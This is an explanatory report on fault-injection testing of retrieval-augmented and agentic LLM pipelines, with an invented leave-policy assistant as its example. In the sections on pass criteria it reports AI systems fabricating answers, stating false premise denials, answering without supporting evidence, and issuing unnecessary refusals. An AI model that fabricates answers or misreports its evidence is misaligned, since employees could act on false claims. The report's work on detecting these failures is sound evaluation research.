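A pipeline's settings affect how much damage a retrieval fault can do. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) examined this with 56 runs of one pipeline, each using the same 500 questions about Wikipedia passages. Muthyam varied the chunk size, the number of chunks retrieved and the use of a reranker in 32 runs, replaced some of the retrieved chunks with random ones in another 12, and repeated four configurations with three random seeds each in the last 12.

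Chunking lost some answers before any search began. With chunks of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 23 of the 500 answers were lost, compared with three at 140 tokens. The software had split some answers across two chunks and discarded leftover pieces of 20 tokens or fewer. The policy assistant's tester can catch this by searching the finished chunks for every evidence quotation in the reference set.

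Retrieving more chunks made the right passage more likely to be among them, but the answer score improved only up to three chunks. This score measures word overlap with the stored answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Chunks retrieved | Right passage retrieved | Answer score | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 0.474 | 425 |
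| 5 | 83.4% | 0.426 | 470 |

Muthyam suggests that the additional passages may distract the model, but also mentions truncation, which seems at least as likely. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022, and the software truncated its input at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so truncation may have removed it. With five chunks, the answer score was 0.242 for chunks of 120 tokens and 0.524 for chunks of 140 tokens, although the search found the right passage almost equally often. Distraction alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result is weak evidence about current models, which accept far longer inputs, but it is a good reason to log the exact text that reaches the generator.

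In the noise runs, each retrieved chunk had a fixed chance of being swapped for a random chunk from the collection. Muthyam averaged the results over four configurations.

| Chance of replacement | Right passage retrieved | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 0.548 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.485 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 0.442 |

The decline is steady and much larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Muthyam also reports a run without noise for one configuration, which used five chunks of 140 tokens. With 20% noise in that configuration, the share of questions with the right passage fell from 85.0% to 70.6%, but the answer score fell only from 0.524 to 0.489.

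Random replacement needs no evidence labels, but it is inefficient. If each of the policy assistant's 160 questions depended on one chunk, a 20% chance of replacement would remove the evidence for about 32 of them per round, while a targeted fault would remove it for all 160. Random passages are also easy for the model to ignore, since most are unrelated to the question. Naveed and colleagues' generator fault is a harder test because it uses passages about similar names.

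### Locating the faulty stage from the logs

A tester who injects a single fault knows where it is, but in ordinary runs someone has to work out which stage went wrong. Naveed and colleagues built a tool, RAGLog, to identify that stage using only the logged calls, without reference answers.

RAGLog first sorts the calls by stage and extracts each stage's input and output. It then uses simple rules to check for problems such as a name or date missing from the rewritten query, and a small embedding model to measure how similar the question is to each chunk. It also sends five prompts to a small LLM, Claude Haiku 5.5 by default, to check for faults that can only be detected by understanding the text.

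One of these prompts has the LLM trace the evidence through the pipeline. The LLM lists the pieces of information that the question requires and looks for each one in the chunks and the answer. For the holiday question, one such piece is the carry-over limit. If none of the twenty retrieved chunks contains the limit, the retriever probably failed. If only the fifteen chunks that the reranker dropped contain it, the reranker probably failed. If the generator received the limit but didn't use it in the answer, the generator failed.

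Finally, a separate statistical classifier for each stage combines the measurements from the whole run into a probability that the stage was faulty. The researchers trained the classifiers on 1,000 labelled runs with other questions. They compared RAGLog with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which received the same logs. Claude Code ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, like RAGLog, and Codex ran on the stronger GPT-5.5.

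| Measure | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty stages found in ordinary runs | 78% | 46% | 40% |
| Flagged stages that were really faulty | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Fault-free ordinary runs flagged by mistake | 13.6% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Confirmed injected faults located | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| Cost per question in ordinary runs | $0.005 | $0.011 | $0.037 |

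RAGLog took about five seconds per run. Its advantage was greatest in the 202 faulty runs that still produced a correct answer. It identified a faulty stage in 144 of them, compared with 59 for Claude Code and 32 for Codex. All three systems scored higher on injected faults than on natural ones, so tests with injected faults may overestimate their reliability in use.

The scores measure agreement with the LLM judges, so any errors in the judges' labels affect the scores. RAGLog's F1 score also dropped to 0.67 on pipelines absent from its training data. False alarms would also be a problem in a system that rarely fails. RAGLog's detection rate for whole runs is 84%, so if 50 of 1,000 runs contained a fault, it would flag about 42 of them. It would also flag about 129 of the 950 fault-free runs, making about three out of four alarms false.

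For the 160 reference questions, the policy assistant's tester can use ordinary software to check whether each stored evidence quotation is in the retrieved chunks and in the chunks passed on. This is simpler than using a detector like RAGLog, which is more useful for employees' new questions because they have no labels.

### Agents that search more than once

RAGLog doesn't support agents that decide for themselves when to search again. Such an agent can repair a retrieval fault by rewording its query, but it can also base its next search on a wrong result. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) injected faults into a chosen search and let the agent continue. The faults included an empty result, irrelevant documents, a false claim and outdated evidence.

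The questions required three linked searches, and the agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, had answered them all correctly when no fault was injected. It still gave the right answer in 82% of runs with a fault in the first search, 84% with one in the second and 82% with one in the third. On an easier set of questions, it was right in 96% of runs with a fault in the first search and 98% with one in the second.

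A wrong fact in an otherwise relevant passage did more damage. In tests with two models, the agents answered correctly in 71% of runs when the wrong fact was in the first search, 70% when it was in the second and 27% when it was in the third. Only 48 runs had the fault in the third search, and all of them used the harder questions, so the fault's position may not be the only reason for the drop.

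These rates depend on how long the fault lasts. Pothuru and colleagues altered the result of one search but left the collection intact, so a later search could still find the correct passage. To imitate a gap in the index, the tester of the policy assistant should therefore withhold the carry-over rule from every search in the run. To imitate a temporary error, the tester should withhold it from a single search. The researchers didn't measure how often an undisturbed agent fails when it resumes from the same point, so ordinary variation may account for some of the failures.

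Once an agent has reacted to a fault, the source of the problem is much harder to trace from the log. In the failed runs with empty, irrelevant, false or outdated results, an LLM judge that knew the right answer identified the altered search in only 26% of cases when it was the first search, 25% when it was the second and 43% when it was the third. With agents, it is therefore especially important for the injector to record which search it altered and how.

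## Injecting faults into model calls and tool calls

Even when its documents are correct and retrieval works, the invented policy assistant depends on services outside the application. To answer the holiday question, it calls an outside provider's LLM three times: to rewrite the question, request the leave record and write the answer. It also calls the staff database. When one of these calls fails, ordinary software often reacts before the LLM receives anything, so the test covers that software as well as the model.

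### What can go wrong with a call

Most of these services communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and exchange data as JSON, a text format with named fields. Every HTTP reply has a status code, such as 200 for success, 429 for too many requests, or 500 for an internal server error.

| Fault | Injected change | In the invented example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Hold back the reply for longer than the caller waits | The leave record doesn't arrive within 60 seconds | Retry once or twice, then report that the record is unavailable |
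| Rate limit | Return status 429 and a waiting time | The LLM provider rejects all calls for 20 seconds | Wait as long as the provider asks |
| Server error | Return status 500 | The LLM provider returns no answer | Retry after a pause |
| Cut-off stream | Close the connection partway through the reply | The answer stops after "You have eight unused days" | Discard the fragment or mark it as incomplete |
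| Malformed JSON | Remove a bracket | The software can't read the model's request for the leave record | Send the error to the model and ask for a new request |
| Refusal | Replace the reply with a polite refusal | The rewriter returns "I can't help with that" | Search with the original question |
| Changed schema | Rename an argument or change its type | The staff database no longer accepts "year" | Load the current tool description, or report the problem |
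| Different model | Send the call to a weaker model | The answer overlooks the carry-over limit | The assistant can't tell, so its operators have to |

A refusal arrives with a success code, so the software treats it like any other reply. If the rewriter refuses, the retriever may search the company's documents for "I can't help with that", and the generator then has to answer without the carry-over rule. A refusal from the generator would be less harmful because the employee would see it. Since the harm depends on which call returns the refusal, testers have to record that call in the fault record.

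A cut-off answer can look complete. An employee who reads only "You have eight unused days" may conclude that all eight carry over. LLM services usually return a separate field showing why the model stopped, such as having finished or reached the length limit. A tester can shorten the text but leave this field at "finished", which gives the software no sign of the fault, or also change the field so that the software can detect it. Both versions are worth testing.

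A changed schema can also cause either an explicit or a silent failure. Suppose the staff database renames the argument "year" to "leave_year", but the assistant still sends the old name. A strict database rejects the call with an error, while a lenient one ignores the argument and returns absences from every year, so the assistant subtracts too many days.

When simulating a timeout, the tester has to decide whether the request still reaches the service. If the injector forwards the request and withholds only the reply, the service may already have acted, and a retry could book the same leave twice.

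### Where to inject the fault

A tester can inject these faults at three positions, and each leaves something out.

| Position | Can imitate | Cannot imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around the function that calls the model | Delays, altered answers, and errors that remain after all retries | Broken connections, and the client library's reaction to them |
| HTTP proxy | Status codes, delays, broken streams and malformed replies | Faults in calls that stay inside the application |
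| Tool interface | Missing tools, hangs, changed schemas and wrong values | Faults in the model's own replies |

Many client libraries, the ready-made code an application uses to call an LLM service, retry certain errors automatically. An error raised in a wrapper around the library skips these retries, which may make the system look more fragile than it is. A proxy between the library and the service avoids this, because the library handles an injected status code exactly like a real one.

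Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool injects faults from inside the application. It can delay a model call or raise a rate-limit, timeout or network error, and it can make a tool time out or appear not to be installed. There are also stand-alone proxies, such as agentbreak, which has a mode for real traffic to LLM providers. *When Agentic Executions Fail* also injects faults into guardrails, which check what an agent may do, and into requests between agents, for instance by sending a request to the wrong agent.

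None of these positions gives access to the provider's servers, so the tester can imitate a server fault only by reproducing its visible effect, such as a slower or worse answer.

### Faults in the model's replies

*AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injects faults at the HTTP interface to the model. It replaces, in the running program, the function that sends web requests, so the agent's code stays the same. The request goes to the real model, and the injector alters the reply before the agent receives it.

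The tool injects six basic faults: an error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut at 30% of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format, such as a web page instead of an answer. Each fault can affect either the text of the reply or the tool call the model requests. It can occur once, at every call, at random in 30% of calls, or in the first three calls. This gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Another nine vary the position of the fault, and eight imitate more complex events such as a content filter, for a total of 65.

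Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four models. According to the code page, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, they rebuilt all the systems on one framework and left out tasks in which the fault never triggered. The table shows how many percentage points four of the systems lost, on average across the fault configurations, on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| System | Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
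|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Planner, coder and debugger in sequence | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation between coder and executor | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Repeated rounds of collaboration | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

AgentChaos' project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, concludes that the ranking is the same for all four models and that the arrangement of the agents determines robustness. The figures support this only for MapCoder, which always lost the most. Of the other three, MAD lost the most with Claude and EvoMAC with the other models.

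MapCoder is a pipeline, so each agent builds on the previous one's output. A single early fault lowered the success rate of pipeline systems by up to 84 points. The fifth system, a single agent with tools, lost only 0.9 points, but it was tested on a different benchmark with much longer software tasks. If an agent solves few of those tasks without faults, its success rate can't fall by much.

Truncation reduced performance the most, while garbled characters reduced it by less than seven points. According to the project page, agents usually notice errors and timeouts and try again, but they mistake a shortened reply for a normal one. Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards, with an accuracy of 4.3%.

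However, the injected "server error" may differ from a real one. In the sample log on the package page, the agent receives the sentence "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." as if the model had written it. If the status code remains 200, a client library normally won't retry the call. The test then shows how an agent handles an error message in place of an answer. To test whether retries work, the tester also has to change the status code.

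### Faults between an agent and its tools

In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo (2025) placed an injector between an agent and its tools by wrapping the function that runs each tool. The agent had five simple tasks, such as converting 150 euros into dollars at a given rate. Iannillo ran every combination of five faults, five tasks and three OpenAI models three times, for 225 runs. Each fault lasted the whole run, and each run had a 60-second limit.

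| Fault | Correct | Different answer, no error | Time ran out | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled value | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong value | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

Agents rejected most of the garbled values and worked out the answer themselves, but they relayed more than half of the slightly wrong ones. When the date tool was unreachable, the two older models used 2023 as the year.

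In all 15 correct runs in the last row, the agent never called the tool, so the fault was never triggered and the runs don't show that agents can survive a hanging tool. An agent can't end such a wait itself because the model produces no text until the tool call returns, so the surrounding software has to set a time limit. The slow replies caused no failures because they arrived within the 60-second limit, but a shorter limit could have made them time out.

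*ReliabilityBench* also wraps the tools, but injects faults at random into roughly 15% to 20% of calls. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Two kinds of agent made 80 runs in total for each type of fault.

| Injected faults | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 (98.75%) |
| Partial replies only | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Mixed faults | 77 of 80 (96.25%) |
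| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 (93.75%) |

Ordinary variation could explain the paper's finding that rate limits do the most harm, since only four runs separate the best result from the worst. The high success rates also don't show that partial replies are harmless, because most calls had no faults and the tasks needed only about two to five calls.

Random draws also simulate rate limits poorly, because a real limit depends on how many calls the client has made recently. An immediate retry usually fails and a later one succeeds, whereas in *ReliabilityBench* both have the same chance of succeeding. To test whether the policy assistant waits long enough before retrying, the proxy should count the calls in the last minute and reject those above the limit.

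### A fault mix drawn from public reports

Iannillo and colleagues based their fault mix on public reports from projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents call tools. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 public code repositories for MCP tools, along with the bug reports and proposed changes in them. After filtering, 57,240 discussions remained.

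GPT-4o classified each discussion by the type of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 and largely agreed. About three quarters of the discussions didn't describe a failure, and 13,824 described one whose type and duration were clear. The probability of each combination of type and duration in the test was its share of these 13,824 discussions. For example, permanent error messages appeared in 9,075, so their probability was 66%.

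The mix is 71% error messages, 19% wrong or badly formatted content, and 10% late or missing replies. Permanent faults make up 91% of it, partly because public reports over-represent them. The injector leaves out truncated replies and changed schemas.

The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Every combination ran three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the injector, with an injector that passed everything on unchanged, and with faults. Scores under the first two conditions were similar, so the injector itself probably did not cause the damage. The tester of the policy assistant can run the same check.

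With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished more than 90% of their runs, but most answers were much worse. In 55 of the 450 runs meant to include faults, no fault was triggered. Excluding those runs, the drop is 67%.

The mix of faults that reached the agents also differed from the plan. Temporary faults made up almost 9% of the planned faults but only nine of the 1,905 delivered. A permanent fault hit every call after it started, while an intermittent one hit at most one call in ten, and half of the runs had no more than two calls. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about temporary faults. Testers should report both the planned and delivered mix of faults.

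Agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary. One agent noted that all three tools had denied it access, but kept trying with slightly different inputs until it ran out of steps. Others skipped the tools. One converted units from memory, and the LLM judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. If the policy assistant skipped the leave record in this way, it would have to invent the employee's absences.

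The choice of framework may also matter. Agents built with LangChain finished 95% to 97% of runs with injected faults, compared with 88% to 95% for those built with the OpenAI Agents SDK. Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, partly because the frameworks made different numbers of calls and so received different numbers of faults.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the damage

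When several agents work together, one agent's reply becomes the next one's input. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three such systems by changing prompts, rewriting the agents' outputs or redirecting messages. One of them, MetaGPT, writes software in a fixed sequence of steps. Another, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and can send it back for correction. In the third, Camel, two agents take the roles of user and assistant and shop on a simulated website.

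Of the tasks it solved in a clean run, MetaGPT still solved 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5 when an injected fault made the plan impossible to carry out, for example by adding a step that used a nonexistent tool. Table-Critic still solved more than 89% with either model, because its judge caught the bad plan and requested a new one.

When a message lost important information, MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, while Camel still solved about 67%. MetaGPT's agents share a store of messages, so a later agent can look up what is missing. Badly formatted tool calls had little effect on MetaGPT and Table-Critic, because the tool returned an error and the system tried again. Duplicated and misdirected messages hardly affected MetaGPT, because ordinary software filters them out before any model reads them.

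Faulty instructions were much more harmful. When task descriptions were contradictory or vague, MetaGPT still solved at most 14% of the tasks it had solved without faults, and Table-Critic still solved 17% to 41%. As with ambiguous questions in retrieval tests, some of these losses may not be real failures.

Each system worked on a different kind of task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of how the agents were arranged from the effect of task difficulty. Camel also solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks in a single clean run, so ordinary variation may explain some of its losses. *AgentChaos* is better evidence that pipelines are fragile, because its four multi-agent systems worked on the same tasks.

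The results suggest adding a check between the policy assistant's stages. If the rewritten query contains no word related to the question, the software can discard it and search with the original question.

### Do stronger models tolerate faults better?

The five studies give different answers, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iannillo | "gpt-4-mini", GPT-4 and o3 | 55%, 64% and 79% of faulted runs correct |
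| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters | No detectable difference in the share of the clean score that remained |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 0.6 points apart |
| *AgentChaos* | Four models from 2025 | MapCoder lost 46 to 49 points with each |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 | GPT-5 up to 22 points better or 64 points worse, depending on the fault |

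In Iannillo's experiment, o3 gave 11 more correct answers than GPT-4. Six of them came from runs with a hanging tool that o3 never called. Doing simple arithmetic without a calculator is a sensible way to avoid a fault, but no model can avoid one this way when the task needs outside data, such as the leave record needed to work out an employee's absences.

The study of MCP faults has a similar limit. Most of its faults were permanent error messages, and a better model can't get the data if every way of reaching it keeps failing. The larger model finished 91.1% of its faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from −0.2 to 9.3 points. About half of the gap also existed without faults. The larger model made more calls that met a fault, and nearly all its unfinished runs ran out of time. When it finished, its answers were slightly better. The data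 can't rule out a modest advantage for either size.

The tie in *ReliabilityBench* is even weaker evidence, because its model comparison combines runs with and without faults and includes runs with reworded tasks.

Jia and colleagues found that a stronger model helped most clearly when the correct information was still available. When they replaced facts in MetaGPT's messages with plausible false ones, GPT-5 still solved 45% of the tasks it had solved before, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 checked the false claims against the original task and corrected some of them.

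The result reversed when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust all answers without checking them, and then put errors into those answers. GPT-5 kept 6% of its solved tasks and DeepSeek-V3 kept 71%. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the answers anyway. Developers normally want a model to follow instructions, so this result is a poor reason to choose the weaker model. It does show that the system needs a check on its prompts that doesn't rely on the model disobeying them.

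A stronger model therefore seems most useful against silent faults that contradict something else the model can read. For timeouts and server errors, the retry rules in the surrounding software probably matter more. None of the five studies tested a leading model from late 2026, so these effects may now be larger or smaller.

### Degraded models that return no errors

An LLM service can also get worse while every call appears to succeed. In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

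The affected requests still returned answers, so a count of failed calls would have missed the problem. Anthropic's evaluations also missed what users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

A provider may also change a model on purpose while keeping its name. The tester can imitate both situations with a proxy that replaces the model name in the request, so that a weaker model answers. The reply must still show the original name, or the software could detect the swap. To imitate the stray characters, the proxy can insert a few into a small share of the answers.

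Which calls the proxy alters matters as much as how it alters them. According to Anthropic, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to reach the same server with follow-up questions. A proxy that picks calls at random would instead spread the faults thinly across all users. To reproduce the pattern Anthropic described, it should pick whole conversations.

A small share of bad answers is hard to detect. Suppose the weaker model fails on 10% of the 160 questions that the policy assistant normally answers correctly, and the proxy sends 16% of the runs to it. One round of all the questions would then contain 160 × 0.16 × 0.10, or about 2.6, additional failures, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The tester should therefore first send every run to the weaker model, which would produce about 16 additional failures and show which questions the change affects. The company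 can then ask the live assistant those questions every day, using the invented employees' records, and investigate if several answers change at the same time.

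## Setting pass criteria for faulted runs

When a proxy swaps in a weaker model, the tester can count changed answers as failures, because the documents are intact and the clean run's answer is still right. This criterion doesn't work when a fault removes the evidence. Suppose an employee with eight unused days asks the invented policy assistant how many carry over. The assistant answered "five" in the clean run, but in the faulted run the retriever withholds the carry-over rule. The right response is now that it can't find the rule, yet the tester would count that as a failure because it differs from the clean run's answer. If the assistant instead guessed "five" because many companies have that limit, it would pass. Tuning the assistant to this criterion would therefore reward guessing.

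### Correct answers, honest failures and fabrications

Kaynar and colleagues avoid this problem by grading each faulted run as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication. A run is correct if the agent reaches the right result, even indirectly, and an honest failure if the agent gives no result.

Some replies look like honest failures but state something false. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about Minecraft features newer than the documents available to them. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give zero. The correct answer is four points. The researchers call this a premise denial. The policy assistant would do the same if it couldn't find the carry-over rule and replied that the company doesn't allow carry-over. An employee who believed that reply could lose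 five days of leave, so the tester should count premise denials as fabrications.

Whether premise denials count as abstentions can change a study's conclusions. Thakur and colleagues found that when models had no documents, turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention for 8 of 13 models, mostly because they switched to premise denials. When the researchers counted denials as abstentions, their findings about reasoning changed.

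The criteria must also cover mixed replies, such as "I can't find the rule, but you can probably carry over five days." Grading these by the unsupported claim is safest, since an employee may well act on it.

### Which outcomes pass for which fault

A fabrication fails under every fault. Whether the other two outcomes pass depends on what the fault leaves available.

| Fault | Correct answer | Honest failure |
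|---|---|---|
| Distracting passages around the evidence | Passes | Fails, because the evidence was there |
| Evidence withheld, but a second document repeats it | Passes | Fails, though it does little harm |
| Timeout that clears on retry | Passes | Passes only after the agreed number of retries |
| Evidence withheld, with no other source | Passes only if other text the model received supports it | Passes |
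| Permission denied | Passes only if it comes from a permitted source | Passes |
| Missing row, with a clue that it is missing | Passes if the assistant found the complete data | Passes |
| Missing row, without a clue | Possible only if the row doesn't affect the answer | Can't be expected |

In the last case, a pass criterion makes sense only for the staff database, which should return an error, and not for the assistant.

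Each fault needs its own limit, because a system can handle one well and another badly. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage supported a plausible wrong answer. A tester who only withheld evidence would have considered these models very safe.

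A limit on fabrications needs a matching limit on unnecessary refusals, or an assistant that never answers would pass. Setiawan tested a check that made a model abstain if its answer conflicted with its own memory. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but the models also withheld many correct answers. Setiawan counts a refusal as unnecessary only if the model can answer the question when given good evidence. The policy assistant's 160 questions already meet that condition.

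### Correct answers without evidence

Suppose the tester withholds the evidence for all 160 questions in one round, and the assistant answers 96 (60%) correctly, fails honestly on 44 and fabricates on 20. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar accuracy for the leading models of the time, which answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages didn't contain enough information. Often the model had learned the answer in training. In other cases it guessed a yes-or-no answer, filled in one missing link, or picked the right meaning of an ambiguous question. Some passages had also been wrongly labelled as insufficient.

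Few of the 96 should come from the model's memory, because the tester has already replaced questions that the model could answer without documents. A second document may repeat the rule, or the missing rule may not affect the answer, as with the employee who has three unused days. In the employee's case, the assistant still has no basis for saying that all three days carry over.

Researchers disagree about how to grade such answers. Kaynar and colleagues compare the final answer with the known one, so a lucky guess counts as correct. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) counts any answer as a violation if the document collection doesn't contain it. The researchers asked three commercial products 18 questions that the collection couldn't answer, three times each. The product based on Google's Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were factually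 correct. The researchers, who work for one of the other two vendors, suspect that answering without support would lead to fabrications on private documents, where the model can't rely on what it learned in training, but they didn't test this.

The stricter rule suits the policy assistant, whose documents change. For each of the 96 answers, the tester checks whether anything in the text the model received supports it, and counts unsupported answers as fabrications. The 20 fabrications counted before this check are therefore a minimum, and the calculations below use that count.

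### How far judges agree

Two judges may sort the same answers differently. Kaynar and colleagues first had LLM judges sort runs by behaviour, with categories such as retry loop, drift from the task and fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same category for 67% of 216 runs. When the two models instead compared each final answer with the known answer and chose among the three outcomes, they agreed on 94% of the same runs.

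If two judges each label 90% of runs "correct" at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula with which Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance.

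Kappa was 0.58 for the behaviour categories and 0.91 for the outcomes. These values imply chance agreement of about 21% and 33%:

- Behaviour: (0.67 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.58
- Outcomes: (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.91

On a widely used scale, the first value is "moderate" and the second is "almost perfect", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, describes the scale's boundaries as arbitrary. The outcome categories were also fewer and simpler, so access to the known answer may not be the only reason for the improvement. Either way, pass criteria should use outcomes. Behaviour categories still help to show why a run failed.

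Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two older models could tell answers that the documents supported from those they didn't, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1-nano wrote plausible explanations in the proper format but scored only 0.60. GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.62 on legal contracts. Newer judges may do better, but the researchers recommend checking any judge against at least 100 human-labelled answers from the field it will judge.

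When the pass limit is strict, even a good judge's errors can distort the result. Suppose a judge flags 90% of fabrications but also 5% of all other answers. If the assistant never fabricated, the judge would still flag about eight of the 160 answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to adjust the pass limit for these errors, using a small set of human labels to estimate both rates. With only 160 answers, the personnel department can also review every answer that the judge flags, plus a sample of the rest.

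### Absolute limits, relative limits and rules without exceptions

An absolute limit stays the same whatever the clean system scores. For example, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires at least 80% of tasks and 95% of safety tests to succeed. A relative limit restricts how far a score may fall below a baseline. Zeloni and colleagues compare a new version with the old one and by default ignore drops of up to three percentage points. They also list failures, including leaks of personal data, that block a release regardless of the other results.

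| Limit | Invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | With evidence withheld, the fabrication rate is below 10% | The result depends on how hard the chosen questions are |
| Relative | With distracting passages, correct answers fall by at most five points from the clean baseline | Small permitted drops can add up over several releases |
| No exceptions | The assistant never shows an employee someone else's leave record | A test without a violation doesn't prove that none will occur |

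A relative limit on correct answers suits only faults that leave the evidence in place, because correct answers should become rarer when the evidence is gone.

The people who deal with the consequences should set the limits. For the policy assistant, that is the personnel department, which has to correct wrong answers about leave. Engineers can advise on which limits a 160-question test can check. The developers shouldn't decide alone, because their release depends on the result.

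One way to set a pass criterion is to decide how many correct answers would make up for one fabrication. For example, do Rosario and colleagues give one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus four for a wrong answer. If an assistant has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. The hypothetical result, with 96 correct answers, 20 wrong and 44 declined, scores 96 − 4 × 20 = 16 points. If the assistant had guessed in those 44 cases and got 14 right, it would have had more correct answers (110) but scored 110 − 4 × 50 = −90.

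A team has to settle all of this before the first faulted run. Otherwise, after seeing a fabrication rate of 12.5%, it may decide that 15% was always acceptable. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a study of interrupted tool calls, shows one way to document the decision. Xu saved the analysis plan, with its 44 comparisons per operating system, in the code repository before the fault trials. After seeing the first results, Xu added another experiment, wrote a new plan for it and reported it separately. Xu also kept outcomes that nobody could determine in a separate category. The tester of the policy assistant should also decide in advance how to count runs in which the fault never fired.

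### What 20 fabrications in 160 answers show

The observed fabrication rate is 20/160, or 12.5%, but another 160 questions of the same kind would probably give a different number. A confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several ways to calculate one for small tests. The usual textbook formula gives intervals that are too narrow, and if a test has no failures, its interval shrinks to exactly zero. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

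(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.125, *n* = 160 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 8.2% to 18.5%.

If the personnel department requires the upper end to be below 10%, the assistant fails. Its true rate could still be 9%, but passing requires evidence that the rate is low, which this result doesn't provide. The assistant could have passed with at most eight fabrications, since eight would give an upper end of 9.6% and nine would give 10.3%.

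This rule makes it hard for a bad assistant to pass. If the true fabrication rate were exactly 10%, the assistant would have eight or fewer fabrications only about 2% of the time. But an assistant with a true rate of 5%, well within the limit, would fail about 41% of the time. Using more questions would make this less likely. With 400 questions, an assistant could pass with up to 28 fabrications, and one with a true rate of 5% would fail only about 3% of the time.

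Even if the test finds no fabrications, the assistant may still fabricate sometimes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives a "rule of three" that if *n* trials produce no events, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*. For 160 questions, that limit is 1.9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 questions without a fabrication. No realistic number of questions can show that the assistant will always follow a rule without exceptions, such as never showing someone else's leave record. For such a rule, the company should restrict the assistant's access to the database and use the test to check that the restriction works.

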